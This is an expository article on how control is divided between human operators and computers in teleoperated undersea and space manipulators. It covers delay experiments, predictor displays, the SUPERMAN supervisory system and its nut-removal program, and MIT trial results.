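# Human and Computer Control of Teleoperated Systems: How Control Is Divided Between People and Automation

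## Teleoperators and why engineers gave them computers

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and actuators that a person controls from a distance. In 1966 one such machine recovered a hydrogen bomb that the United States had lost in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The bomb lay on a craggy slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. Any vehicle that came close might get tangled in the parachute lines or knock the bomb into deeper water. The crew of the submersible *Alvin* attached an acoustic marker but became entangled. After some nervous moments the vessel came free, and the crew kept their distance from then on. CURV, an unmanned vehicle controlled by cable, made the attachments and brought the bomb up. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis on computer-aided manipulators,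 date the coming of age of unmanned undersea vehicles to this recovery.

Navy engineers had built CURV, the Cable-Controlled Underwater Recovery Vehicle, to fetch torpedoes from the sea floor. According to a history by the Naval Ocean Systems Center (1989), it was 15 feet (4.6 metres) long, weighed a little over a tonne, and could work at 2,000 feet (about 600 metres), a limit the Navy extended to 3,000 feet. A cable carried 50 kilowatts to three electric thrusters, a television camera, a sonar and a mechanical arm. Within a decade of Palomares, more than 50 remote vehicles were working under the sea.

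From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, engineers at MIT studied how much of the operator's work on teleoperators a computer should take over. They studied manipulators for space first and for the deep sea afterwards. They came to favour supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals and a computer handles the movements over short periods.

### Four ways to drive an arm by hand

In direct manual control, the person's movements drive the remote machine continuously, with no computer making decisions. The most important machine here is the manipulator, a mechanical arm with a gripper. It needs six degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, to put its gripper at any point and at any angle, three for position and three for orientation. The MIT engineers compared four forms of manual control, which differ in what the operator's hand controls.

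In switch rate control, the operator has switches for each degree of freedom. Pressing a switch moves the arm in one direction at a preset speed until the operator lets go. Joystick rate control replaces the switches with a stick, and the further the operator pushes it, the faster the arm moves. Both are called "rate" control because the operator's hand sets a speed. The stick's position doesn't show where the gripper is, so the operator has to watch the arm and stop it in time.

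Master-slave control works by position instead. The operator holds a master arm, and the remote slave arm copies its posture. If the operator turns the master's hand and moves it left, the gripper turns and moves left too. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces the first modern master-slave arms to Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory around 1945. Their mechanical linkages let a worker handle radioactive material inside a sealed "hot cell". Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the window into the cell, so the operator could sit as far away as the cable allowed.

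In master-slave control with force feedback, motors on the master push back against the operator's hand when the slave arm meets resistance. One way to sense this resistance is to compare the positions of the two arms. If an obstacle holds the slave back while the master keeps moving, the difference between their positions is a measure of the force.

The value of the return path became clear when Black (1970) switched it off for an experiment at MIT, reported in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. His subjects sometimes drove the gripper hard into the table without knowing it. The pressure pinned the arm so that it could move only up, and the operator might need several attempts to find out why.

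### Why the sea made the question pressing

Most work on ocean resources in the 1970s took place on the continental shelves, which make up less than 8 percent of the oceans' area. A vehicle able to dive to 6,100 metres could reach 98 percent of the sea floor. Sending people down was expensive, because below about 100 metres divers and submersible crews need elaborate equipment to survive the pressure for any length of time. It was also dangerous. Brooks and Sheridan cite accounts of 39 emergencies in 22 submersibles, some of them fatal, and high death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea.

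They also compared the cost of an hour on the bottom for a welding job. The remote vehicle was the cheapest option below 40 metres. But they point out that this comparison leaves out how much faster divers worked, which they estimate was then about four times the speed of teleoperators on average. A remote vehicle therefore saved money on a job only if it cost less than a quarter as much per hour as a diver.

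The case against the crewed submersible was easier to make. Its occupant can feel and handle things outside only through machinery in the hull, and so mainly contributes eyesight. Turbid water blocks the view, and by the late 1970s low-light cameras could work in less light than a person needs, while sonar could form images through water too cloudy for either eyes or cameras. A person aboard still had the advantage of depth perception at close range. If the rest of the visual information could be sent to the surface, the person could stay on the ship, and the vehicle would not need a pressure hull or life support.

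A cable could carry the view to the operator, but at great depth it is heavy and drags in the water. Brooks and Sheridan considered three remedies. Optical fibre would make the signal line thinner, but the vehicle would still need either a thick power cable or short-lived batteries. The remedy they thought most promising was a "garage" that would hang from the ship on a heavy cable and let the vehicle out on a light one. The third was to remove the cable and communicate by sound, which would let the vehicle move anywhere but carry far less data. They estimated that an acoustic channel could carry 30,000 bits a second, compared with 300,000 for coaxial cable and 3 million for optical fibre.

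Sound is also slow, travelling at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so a command takes about 4 seconds to reach a free-swimming vehicle 6,100 metres down. The first sign of the command's effect takes another 4 seconds to return, so the operator waits about 8 seconds in all. That is longer than the round trip for a radio signal between the Earth and the Moon by way of a relay satellite, which Black put at five to six seconds.

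### Moving and waiting

The research began with the Moon in mind. In 1963 Sheridan and William Ferrell, then his doctoral student, reported an experiment in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*. They used a simple arm that could move in two directions and grip. Subjects had to grasp a small block while the experimenters delayed the arm's response by up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell later studied harder tasks.

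Ordinary hand control breaks down when the operator sees the result of each movement late. A person reaching for a cup corrects the movement by eye the whole way. With a three-second delay, the operator sees an error that is three seconds old, corrects it, sees no change, and corrects again. The corrections add up and carry the arm past the target. Most of the operators studied in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) found a solution without coaching. They made a short movement "open loop", meaning without watching its effect, then held still until the picture caught up before making the next. Engineers call this the move-and-wait strategy. It works because the arm has stopped each time the operator looks, so the delayed picture still shows where the arm is.

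The price is time, and Ferrell found that he could predict it from trials without any delay. Each wait costs the delay itself plus a moment to react to the new picture. In outline:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

If a job takes 10 seconds without delay but requires 8 waits with it, and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds, a delay of 3.5 seconds lengthens the job to 10 + 8 × (3.5 + 0.2), or about 40 seconds. The 8-second delay in the deep-sea example lengthens it to about 76 seconds. The number of waits depends on how exact the work is. Ferrell related completion time to an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the distance to cover divided by the error allowed at the end. A short reach to a tight hole may therefore need more corrections than a long reach to a wide target.

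Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so Black tested whether the results held for a proper one, a master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom. He delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one videotape machine and running the tape 26.25 inches, at 7.5 inches a second, to the playback head of a second machine. Three students who had never operated a manipulator each practised for four and a half hours. They then completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay, in which they stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, or fitted a plate over a peg.

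All three operators moved and waited, again without being told to. Jobs took about ten times as long with the delay as without it, and completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The tenfold figure is particular to this delay and these tasks, and Black calls its regularity a coincidence. Brooks and Sheridan, looking across several such studies, report a factor of four or more. Black's separate timings for grasping, carrying and placing the object are more widely useful. The delay lengthened all three steps, but placing, which needs the most precision, took up a larger share of the total than it did without the delay. Waiting was also hard work, because operators had to hold the master arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time and their breathing alone could make it drift.

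Force feedback is useful at close range but harmful when it is delayed. The late force pushes the operator's hand and moves the master arm, which sends the slave a command the operator did not intend. The effects of that command then return to the operator after a further delay. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment show that continuous, delayed force feedback to the hand holding the control makes the system unstable.

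### Verplank's predictor display

One response to the delay leaves every decision with the operator and changes only what the operator sees. William Verplank, a colleague of Sheridan's at MIT, worked this out in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* for steering a vehicle over the sea floor by acoustic link. The link's limited capacity added to the delay from travel time. A coarse television picture of 80,000 bits takes 8 seconds to send at 10,000 bits a second. At a depth of about 1,500 metres, where sound takes 1 second each way, at least 10 seconds pass between the camera capturing a scene and the vehicle receiving any response to it. Because each picture stays on the screen until the next is complete, the gap can grow to 18 seconds, and the vehicle keeps moving throughout.

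His remedy was to draw the vehicle's predicted position as a symbol on the last picture received. A computer on the surface calculates this position from the operator's commands and a simple model of how the vehicle responds. The symbol moves as soon as the operator moves the stick, so the operator in effect steers the symbol, and the real vehicle follows out of sight.

Verplank tested the idea on a simulator. The screen showed a random landscape in perspective, redrawn every 8 seconds, with two straight ridges marking the course. Pushing the joystick forward set the vehicle's speed, and pushing it sideways set the rate of turn. The vehicle stayed at a constant height. The predictor symbol was a square drawn in perspective. Operators were at first confused about how the view would jump when a new picture came in, so Verplank added a second, stationary figure at the spot from which the camera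 would take the next picture. Dotted lines showed the camera's field of view from there.

Without the predictor, operators could keep to a ridge only at extremely slow speed, and half the course took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With it, they moved almost continuously and finished the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures, more than three times as fast. Verplank also tried sending a picture only when the operator asked for one. This cut the number of pictures to between a half and a third of what it had been. Total time stayed about the same because operators went back to move-and-wait with longer moves, driving faster and then stopping for 10 seconds while the picture came.

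Verplank's results are preliminary, as he said. He reports typical runs rather than averages over a group of operators, and he tested only one set of delays and one very simple vehicle. More important, his simulated sea had no currents. The predictor relies on a model, so if the model leaves out a current, the real vehicle will drift away from the symbol while the operator keeps steering by the symbol. Verplank proposed correcting the model with position fixes from acoustic beacons, which arrive sooner than pictures, and estimating the current from the difference between the predicted and measured positions.

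The idea carried over to arms. Sheridan (1984) reported that a computer-drawn manipulator, laid over the delayed video, cut completion times for a variety of tasks by "50-150 percent" at delays of one to three seconds. A time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the percentages are presumably relative to the shorter time, which would mean that operators without the predictor took up to two and a half times as long.

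A predictor still requires the operator to stay at the controls, and it doesn't help when the link fails completely. Brooks and Sheridan wanted a vehicle that could continue its task, stop, or return to the surface by itself if the signal dropped out. They also saw that a low-bandwidth channel suits short coded instructions much better than a continuous stream of hand movements. Both are reasons to give the vehicle an onboard computer that can act on sensor data.

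### The 1978 report

The US Office of Naval Research contract that helped pay for Verplank's display also produced *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page technical report on work done between March 1977 and June 1978. It was written to review the field, though later readers know it mostly for its scale of ten levels of automation. It covers remotely operated submersibles, undersea tasks and ways to analyse them, the relative roles of human and computer, and the hardware for sensing, communication, propulsion and manipulation. It also covers programming languages and algorithms for computer-aided arms, experimental findings about human operators, theoretical models of supervisory control, and the research still to be done.

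Its authors wanted modest computer aid for teleoperators and argued against waiting for fully autonomous robots. Their case came down to these assertions:

- Undersea work demands ever more depth, speed and accuracy. Some tasks are always the same and suit fixed automation, but many differ each time and do not.
- Human divers are near their limits, and go beyond them only at serious risk and cost.
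- Teleoperators can extend human perception and judgement into such places, but those of the day sense poorly, handle things clumsily, and distort what passes between person and machine.
- Computers are quickly becoming smaller and cheaper and need less power.
- Nobody yet has robots intelligent enough to do one-of-a-kind tasks alone, or the understanding to build them.
- Unreliability costs so much under the sea that designers have to be conservative.
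- The quickest and most reliable course is therefore to add some computer aid to teleoperators and to keep human sensing, memory and decision, at least for the higher levels of planning and control.
- In the long run computers may take over some human functions, but they will put greater demands on others, and the need for good interaction between person and computer will grow.

Some of these assertions depend more than others on when they were made. The variety of undersea tasks rules out only *fixed* automation. Concluding that a person must be in charge also requires assuming that no machine could cope with novelty, which was a claim about the machines of 1978. The point about unreliability depends less on the date, since a robot that succeeds on nine dives in ten is still not good enough if the vehicle is lost on the tenth. The last assertion is a forecast that contradicts the common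 expectation that a person has less to do, and matters less, as the machine improves.

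## Supervisory control: what the person does and what the computer does

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank defined supervisory control as a hierarchy with a person above a remote device that has sensors, actuators and its own computer. The device can make decisions and control its own actions, but only over short periods and under restricted conditions. The person monitors it and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it.

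A plain teleoperator has no onboard computer. The limits on time and conditions reflect how little the machine can do alone. An arm might remove a nut unaided, but it could not work out why a valve leaks. A person who is unhappy with the work can take the controls, or change the instructions and let the computer continue. The definition doesn't specify how long a "short" period is, which leaves some borderline cases unresolved.

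### A supervisor and a subordinate

Brooks and Sheridan credit the idea to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed in 1967 that a person could direct a machine in deep space much as a supervisor at work directs a subordinate. The supervisor plans the staff's work, teaches them how to do it, monitors the results, corrects them when they fall short, and otherwise trusts them to do the work. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) point out that staff turn general directions into detailed actions and then summarize the detailed results for the supervisor. The less intelligent the staff, the more the supervisor has to be involved.

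Supervisory control helps over a delayed link because the operator waits less often. In the earlier deep-sea example, the operator waited 8 times, each time for an 8-second delay plus 0.2 seconds of reaction time, so a 10-second job took about 76 seconds. If one command started the whole job, the operator would wait only once and the job would take about 18 seconds, assuming the arm works as fast alone as it does under the operator's control and succeeds the first time.

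Ferrell and Sheridan also considered building a robot that could handle every contingency by itself. Such a robot and a supervised one both need some intelligence at the remote site, but the supervised one can work with less because a person sets its goals and helps when it gets stuck. They expected direct control to be quickest when the delay was short, but thought it would be better to leave more decisions to the machine as the delay grew. The curves they drew to show this trade-off were a hypothesis and were not based on measurements.

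### Where supervisory control begins and ends

Under supervisory control, the computer reads the sensors and corrects the movement, so the work can continue when the operator's hands leave the controls instead of stopping as it does under direct manual control.

This depends on a strict definition of supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy also use a broader one, which includes computers that only convert the operator's commands into detailed movements, or raw data into a useful display, without acting on feedback themselves. Verplank's predictor display would arguably qualify under the broad definition. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of computer is in use, since everything passes through the computer either way. But the strict definition is more useful here, because the broad one includes almost any machine with a computer between the operator and the motors.

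Full autonomy is at the other end, where the machine deals with whatever happens and nobody has to be available to help it. Supervisory control falls in the middle of a scale that includes machines without a human user. Niemeyer (2016), in the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, instead puts it at the opposite extreme from direct control, which is reasonable for a range that covers only remotely controlled robots, since they all have a human user.

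Engineers who run refineries and power stations use "supervisory control" in a slightly different sense, in which the supervisor can be a computer, whereas in Sheridan's sense it has to be a person. IEEE's *Supervisory Control* describes at least two tiers of equipment. Controllers in the field regulate individual flows or temperatures, and a supervisory level above them receives their combined data. A textbook section on plant control, also titled *Supervisory Control*, has a main computer at the upper level that sends target values to the controllers below. A power station may have both kinds of supervisory control, with operators supervising the main computer.

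Three familiar devices test the definition:

- A thermostat senses the temperature, switches the heating and takes its target from a person. But it can run all winter without anyone checking on it, so in normal use this is automatic control with an adjustable setting. If a gardener watches a greenhouse through a frosty night and overrides the thermostat when necessary, the same device becomes part of a supervisory arrangement.
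- An autopilot holds the height and heading that the pilot selects. The pilot watches the instruments, changes the settings and sometimes takes the controls. Everything fits except the distance, since the pilot is on board. The 1978 authors were writing about teleoperators, and Sheridan and Hennessy later included aircraft without difficulty, so remoteness is not essential to the idea.
- A torpedo that follows a course set before launch has a program written by a person, but nobody can monitor or redirect it on the way. It is autonomous for the length of its run. Verplank noted that unmanned submersibles without a cable had so far been confined to this kind of control, on courses that were either pre-programmed or target-seeking.

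The torpedo shows that whether a system is supervised depends on the period considered. A survey vehicle that runs a fixed course each day is unsupervised during a dive, but it is supervised over a month because a person checks and reprograms it each night. Supervision depends on whether the person can step in while there is still time to affect the result.

The definition of supervisory control sets no strict minimum for how sophisticated the computer must be. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. The "computer" in this case is a set of relays. If this counts, supervisory control is a relation between a person and a machine that can exist even when the machine is very simple.

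### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the person's work into five functions. The task of removing a nut from a wellhead, the fitting on top of an undersea well, illustrates each one.

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do and when it should stop, and break the job into subgoals. The operator decides that the nut has to come off and go into a box.
2. Instruct, which Brooks and Sheridan call teaching: turn the plan into a program or command.
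3. Monitor: watch the automatic work and make small adjustments while it continues.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another, or deal with an emergency by hand. If the gripper catches on a hose, the operator takes over the arm.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan the next job better, perhaps by approaching the nut from the other side.

Three feedback loops connect these functions in the operator's work, and they differ in how long they take. The shortest is within monitoring, where the operator sees a small deviation and adjusts a setting. A longer one runs from intervening back to instructing, because after stopping a task the operator usually has to give new instructions. The longest runs from learning back to planning. The computer closes its own, much faster loop between its sensors and its motors.

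The 1978 list has four roles: planning, ordering an action, adjusting the computer while monitoring, and intervening to take manual control. It does not include learning, which would connect one job to the next. Brooks and Sheridan listed five items in 1979, but the fifth was trusting the computer to do the job without continuous help. By 1984 trust had become a separate subject, which seems right because trust is less a task than an influence on how a person does the other tasks. A supervisor who does not trust the machine will keep checking its details or do the job by hand.

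In an early experiment at MIT in 1966, S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and let practised operators use automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring a block over a hole. The picture disappeared while a routine was running unless operators asked for it. When bugs made the routines unreliable, operators often called up the picture to reassure themselves that the system was still working. Operators were supposed to use as few commands as possible, but the routines did not reduce the total at first, because operators became less economical on the part they still did by hand.

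### Two computers and two kinds of command

A supervisory system usually has a computer at each end of the link. The local computer, which is with the operator, translates commands into a compact code for transmission and displays the data that come back. It can also run a model of the distant machine, which is how a predictor display works. The remote computer, which is on the vehicle, interprets the code, reads the sensors, drives the motors and sends back only what the supervisor needs. Sheridan and Hennessy call the local computer human-interactive and the remote one task-interactive, and in their scheme one human-interactive computer can serve several task-interactive ones.

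The computer beside the arm makes the fast corrections because there is no transmission delay there. A computer on the surface handles the translation and draws the displays, since computers are cheaper to provide and easier to repair there.

The operator can give symbolic or analogic commands. A symbolic command uses an agreed code, such as a typed word or a labelled button. An analogic command resembles what it stands for, as when the operator moves a joystick or master arm to the left to move the gripper left. Displays can also be symbolic, such as a printed force reading, or analogic, such as a television picture.

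Words and gestures are each awkward for some purposes. "Save this program" has no natural gesture. An operator can quickly show the position and angle of a gripper by moving the arm there, but describing them in words or numbers is slow. Ferrell and Sheridan imagined combining the two in a single instruction, with a typed "GET" followed by a movement to indicate the object. Verplank later argued for using both as well.

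Designers also have to decide how much a symbolic command should leave to the computer. Brooks and Sheridan call a language explicit if the operator has to spell out the steps for opening a valve, and implicit if "open the valve" is enough. An implicit command is quicker to give, but that advantage disappears if the computer takes longer to plan the steps than a person would. Brooks and Sheridan also doubted that everyday language was the best model, because people in a hurry tend to shorten it, as when a surgeon says only "scalpel".

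### Predictable and unpredictable work

Brooks and Sheridan place supervisory control on a diagram with two axes. One is the degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. The other is what they call task entropy (a term borrowed from information theory), which ranges from work that someone can specify completely in advance to work that nobody can predict.

A machine that puts the same cap on the same bottle all day is fully automated, and its task is specified in advance. Exploring a wreck by hand control is close to the opposite extreme. Fully automating unpredictable work would require an all-purpose robot, which did not exist in 1978. Supervisory control is for jobs that mix predictable and unpredictable work, and it gives the predictable parts to the computer. As Sheridan put it, "We automate what we understand and can predict", and hope that the human supervisor will take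 care of the rest.

The diagram has no units, and predictability depends on more than the job itself. Collecting a tool is predictable if the tool is always in the same rack, but much less so if someone has left it on the sea floor. A better sensor or a more orderly workplace can therefore make a task easier to automate, even if the computer reasons no better than before. The other half of the principle is fairly called a "hope", because a designer who cannot predict a problem cannot be sure that the supervisor will be able to solve it.

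### SUPERMAN and its states

To test supervisory control, Brooks and Sheridan built a laboratory system at MIT called SUPERMAN, for supervisory manipulation. Brooks later ran timed trials on it. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan write that the operator handles the unpredictable portions of a task and the computer does the better-defined subtasks.

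The operator has a keyboard, a panel of dedicated buttons, and manual controls that include a master arm. What these do depends on which of five states the computer is in:

- STANDBY is the normal state. The operator controls the arm by hand and can enter one of the other states.
- DEFINE is for entering a program, mostly with the dedicated buttons. One press records the arm's present position.
- EDIT lets the operator change, insert, duplicate or delete a line.
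- EXECUTE runs the program. The operator can stop everything with a button, or take control immediately by pulling on the master arm or using the rate switches.
- TAKEOVER covers the passage from computer control back to manual control. The slave arm has moved while the master has not, so the two no longer match, and the system has to remove the mismatch before the operator can continue.

The thesis also lists STOP as a state. The state is always separate from the manual control mode, so an operator can edit a program while the arm remains in master-slave mode.

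### Taking off a nut

The nut-removal program combines recorded positions, small movements and one test of force. To teach it, the operator guides the gripper onto a nut with the master arm and presses a button to record the position. The operator then sets a gripping force with a dial, rotates the hand half a turn, and records that position too. The operator enters the remaining commands with the buttons.

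| Line | Command | Effect when the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | Treats the positions that follow as relative to where the arm is at the start |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of the loop |
| 3 | DPATH | Moves the hand to the first recorded position, on the nut, and stops |
| 4 | GRASP 200 | Closes the gripper with a force of 200 |
| 5 | DPATH | Moves the hand to the second recorded position, which turns the nut 180 degrees |
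| 6 | INCREMENT Y 300 | Pulls the hand 300 counts away from the bolt |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | Tests the resistance in the direction of the pull |
| 8 | GOTO 2 | Runs only if the force is above 100 |
| 9 | GOTO 3 | Runs if the force is not above 100 |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the branch for a nut that is still attached |
| 11 | INCREMENT Y −300 | Returns the hand to where it was before the pull |
| 12 | OPEN | Releases the nut |
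| 13 | GOTO 1 | Goes back for another half-turn |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | Ends the program, with the nut off |

At line 7, the computer executes the next line if the force exceeds the limit of 100 and skips it otherwise. Suppose a nut needs three half-turns. After each of the first two, the thread still holds the nut, so the pull meets resistance and the force rises above 100. The computer executes line 8 and jumps to line 10, where the hand moves back, lets go and starts again. After the third, the nut comes away easily and the force stays low, so the computer skips line 8, and line 9 sends it to the end with the nut still in the gripper.

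The number of turns the nut needs is unpredictable, but the operator doesn't have to specify it because the program can determine it from a sensor reading. Without the force test, the program would only repeat a fixed sequence of movements.

The operator saves the program as NUT-OFF and can join it to another, NUT-IN-BOX, which moves the hand past the edge of a box to a point above its centre, opens the gripper, and moves the hand back out the same way. A single button then runs both programs. When the nut is in the box, the arm returns to the operator's position and the computer gives up control.

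### Why it works on a nut in another place

This program combines an absolute task with a relative one. Dropping the nut into the box is the absolute task, because the box is always in the same place on the vehicle and the arm's joints make the same movements every time. Removing the nut is the relative task. The nut could be anywhere within reach, at any angle, so the joint movements depend on where it is, but the hand's positions stay the same in relation to one another.

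Suppose a hand holds the end of a 20-centimetre wrench and faces the nut. A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the hand 20 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres to its right. This movement is the same relative to the hand's starting position whether the wrench first points east or north, although its direction on a map of the work area differs.

SUPERMAN stores the movement in that second form. A pose, meaning a position together with an orientation, can be written as a matrix, a square table of numbers. For each recorded pose the computer calculates:

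stored step = (starting pose when taught)⁻¹ × (recorded pose)

The inverse, marked −1, removes the original starting position and angle and leaves only the movement from there. When the operator runs the program on another nut, the computer puts the new start in:

new target = (starting pose now) × (stored step)

If the second nut is a metre away and tilted by 30 degrees, every target shifts by a metre and tilts by 30 degrees. The computer then has to find joint angles that put the hand at each target. It can do the first calculation during teaching, so only the second calculation and the search for joint angles remain for the run. The method works for a nut in any position that the arm can reach with room to turn.

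Brooks and Sheridan make a separate distinction between fixed tasks, in which the vehicle and the work stay still relative to each other, and moving tasks, in which they don't. The two distinctions combine:

| | Fixed | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Taking a tool from a rack on the vehicle | Taking a part from a conveyor belt that delivers it the same way every time |
| Relative | Removing a nut after the vehicle has settled on the sea floor | Removing the nut while the vehicle drifts beside it |

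Moving relative tasks are the hardest, because the starting position goes out of date during the job. Brooks and Sheridan proposed a second, jointed arm that would connect the vehicle to the work and measure the changing distance and angle between them. The computer could then keep correcting the working arm as the vehicle drifted, provided the working arm responded faster than the current moved the vehicle.

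### What the person still has to supply

A person must choose removing that nut as the goal before NUT-OFF can run usefully. Choosing goals well also greatly reduces the computer's work. Suppose a gripper, which can be open or closed, and two blocks can each occupy any square of a 10-by-10 grid. There are 200 × 100 × 100, or 2 million, possible arrangements. If block B is in the way of block A, a computer searching for the whole solution by brute force must consider all of them. But if a person tells it to "move B aside, then move A", it has two problems to solve, each with 200 × 100, or 20,000, arrangements.

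The person also supplies the starting position. SUPERMAN has no vision system, so the operator finds the nut on the television screen and puts the gripper on it to show the computer where it is. Any error in the gripper's angle carries over into every later position. This may do no harm with a small nut, but a hand that starts scraping along a cylinder 5 degrees out of line will be more than 4 centimetres off course after half a metre. Brooks and Sheridan suggested fitting sockets to undersea equipment so that the operator could plug in a matching tool and line up the hand exactly.

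The operator must also judge whether the program suits the particular nut, because the force test responds only to resistance. If the gripper slips off, the pull meets no resistance and the program ends as though it had succeeded. If the nut has rusted in place, the force stays high, and the program has no limit on the number of attempts. On a bolt with a left-hand thread, each anticlockwise half-turn tightens the nut, and the program continues until something slips or breaks, or the operator presses STOP.

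## What the undersea trials showed

Two sets of experiments at MIT compared people who could use automatic routines with people who did the same work by hand. The first, in the 1960s, used a simulated arm and a long delay. The second, on SUPERMAN, used a real arm and no delay. Both took place in a laboratory, though the SUPERMAN trials copied jobs that an undersea vehicle would have to do.

### Fewer commands, but no clear saving of time

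In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) displayed a block, a pair of fingers and a stretch of ground with a narrow hole on a computer screen. The operator had to pick up the block, carry it to the hole and set it down inside. The operator controlled the fingers' speed with two knobs, one for each direction, and opened and closed the fingers with switches.

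Three automatic routines covered the delicate parts of the job. The first grasped the block and lifted it, the second lowered it and searched for the hole by touch, and the third set it down and released it. They relied on simulated sensors for touch, weight and speed. While a routine ran, the knobs had no effect, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. Between routines, the operator still had to steer and judge distances.

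Two operators did the job with the routines and without them, each completing at least ten successful runs per condition. These are their averages:

| Delay | Operator | Commands by hand | Commands with routines | Seconds by hand | Seconds with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 | 140 |
| None | Second | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 | 129 |
| 12.8 seconds | First | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 | 207 |
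| 12.8 seconds | Second | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 | 286 |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators but did not clearly save time. The second operator was almost a minute slower with them. The first was 3 seconds faster with them than in the manual session shown here, which he did after getting used to the routines, and more than 50 seconds faster than in an earlier manual session. Without a delay, both operators took roughly 50% longer with the routines than by hand, which irritated them. The number of failed runs did not differ significantly either way.

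One likely reason for the slowness is that the routines stopped everything before proceeding, and the simulated block was heavy and took a long time to stop. Another is that operators still paused to check the result of each step, and they had to start three separate routines and move the block between them. The times are also weak evidence because the experimenter told operators to use as few commands as they could and not to hurry.

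The operators did notice that the job with the delay had become easier. They seemed less strained, and the first operator objected when McCandlish asked him to go back to doing it by hand.

McCandlish also tested how much an operator needs to see, which matters for a vehicle on a slow acoustic link. He let operators see the screen for 0.6 seconds at intervals of 4.2 seconds, and showed them either a moving view or a still. With a 3.2-second delay, a practised operator averaged 127 seconds with the moving view and 128 with the stills. A beginner averaged 140 seconds with the moving view and 176 with the stills, but he did all his runs with stills first, when he may have been learning the job.

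### Six jobs and seven operators

Brooks ran the SUPERMAN trials for his thesis. The operators worked behind a curtain and saw the arm only on television, either through one camera or through two, one of which they could turn and tilt. He chose six tasks for their likeness to undersea work:

- Getting a tool: go to a rack, take hold of a tool handle so that it sits squarely in the gripper, and bring it back. Many undersea tools do the job themselves once they are in place, so fetching them is a large part of the work.
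- Returning the tool: put the handle back on two pins, each an eighth of an inch (3 millimetres) thick.
- Removing a nut without dropping it.
- Sampling: pick up 13 scattered blocks and sort them by size into two buckets.
- Opening or closing a valve.
- Digging: fill a bucket with plastic beads, which stood in for marine soil. This took about nine shovel loads.

Operators did each task with four kinds of manual control: switches, a joystick, a master arm without force feedback, and a master arm with it. Brooks compared each of these with supervisory control. He gave time and errors equal weight, and normally counted a run even if something went wrong in it.

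Seven people took part. The experienced operator was Brooks, who had spent more than 200 hours on various manipulators and knew SUPERMAN very well. Four others trained for about 20 hours on average and competed for bonuses. Two more had only three hours of practice before the trials. Only Brooks did all six tasks. Three people did each of the first four tasks, but one person did the valve and digging tasks, so those results must be Brooks's alone.

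People's performance also varied a good deal. After five minutes of practice, one trainee was faster than Brooks and made fewer errors. With only two or three people per task, one such person could change the average considerably.

### How 1,120 runs became 680

Each operator was to do a task five times in every condition. With two camera arrangements, four manual modes, manual or supervisory operation, and 14 pairings of a person with a task, the full plan came to 2 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 14, or 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680 by dividing the time for a supervised task into two parts:

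supervised task time = person's initialisation time + computer's performance time

Initialisation is whatever the person has to do before the program can start. To remove a nut, the operator drives the gripper to the nut and lines it up, and this takes longer with switches than with a master arm. Performance is the program's own work, which takes practically the same time however the gripper got there. If an operator needed 15 seconds to reach a nut with the joystick and the program needed 40 seconds to unscrew it, the supervised time would be 55 seconds. (These figures are only an illustration.)

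The rack was fixed to the base of the arm, so getting or returning a tool needed no initialisation beyond a button press, and one set of supervised runs could serve for all four manual modes. For the nut and the valve, Brooks calculated the supervised times without separate runs, adding the program's running time to the time operators took to reach the nut in their manual runs. Sampling and digging mix manual and programmed work too closely for this, so he had to test them under supervision directly. For digging, he made a single supervised run of nine scoops in each condition.

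The shortcut is reasonable for estimating times but more generous to supervised control when estimating errors. The expected errors for the supervised nut and valve tasks include only the collisions that operators had while approaching by hand, which assumes that the program made no errors of its own, such as slipping off the nut.

The formula leaves out the time needed to write the program. That is fair for a routine the vehicle will use for years, but not for a job that comes up once. If a program took five minutes to write and saved 20 seconds each time, the operator would have to use it 15 times to break even.

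### Where supervision was faster

Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control except master-slave with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to errors. This is a fair summary of four of the tasks at most. The results for each task were:

| Task | Manual control that was faster than supervision |
|---|---|
| Getting a tool | Master-slave with force feedback |
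| Returning a tool | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Sampling | Master-slave, with or without force feedback |
| Valve, one camera | None |
| Valve, two cameras | The simpler manual modes; supervision helped only with the more complex ones |
| Digging | Master-slave, with or without force feedback |

"Complex" here means hard to use. From easiest to hardest, the controls are master-slave with force feedback, master-slave without force feedback, the joystick and the switches. Supervision helped users of the joystick and the switches on every task. It helped users of a master arm without force feedback only on jobs in which the operator needs to feel resistance, which don't include picking up a loose block or, apparently, digging in plastic beads.

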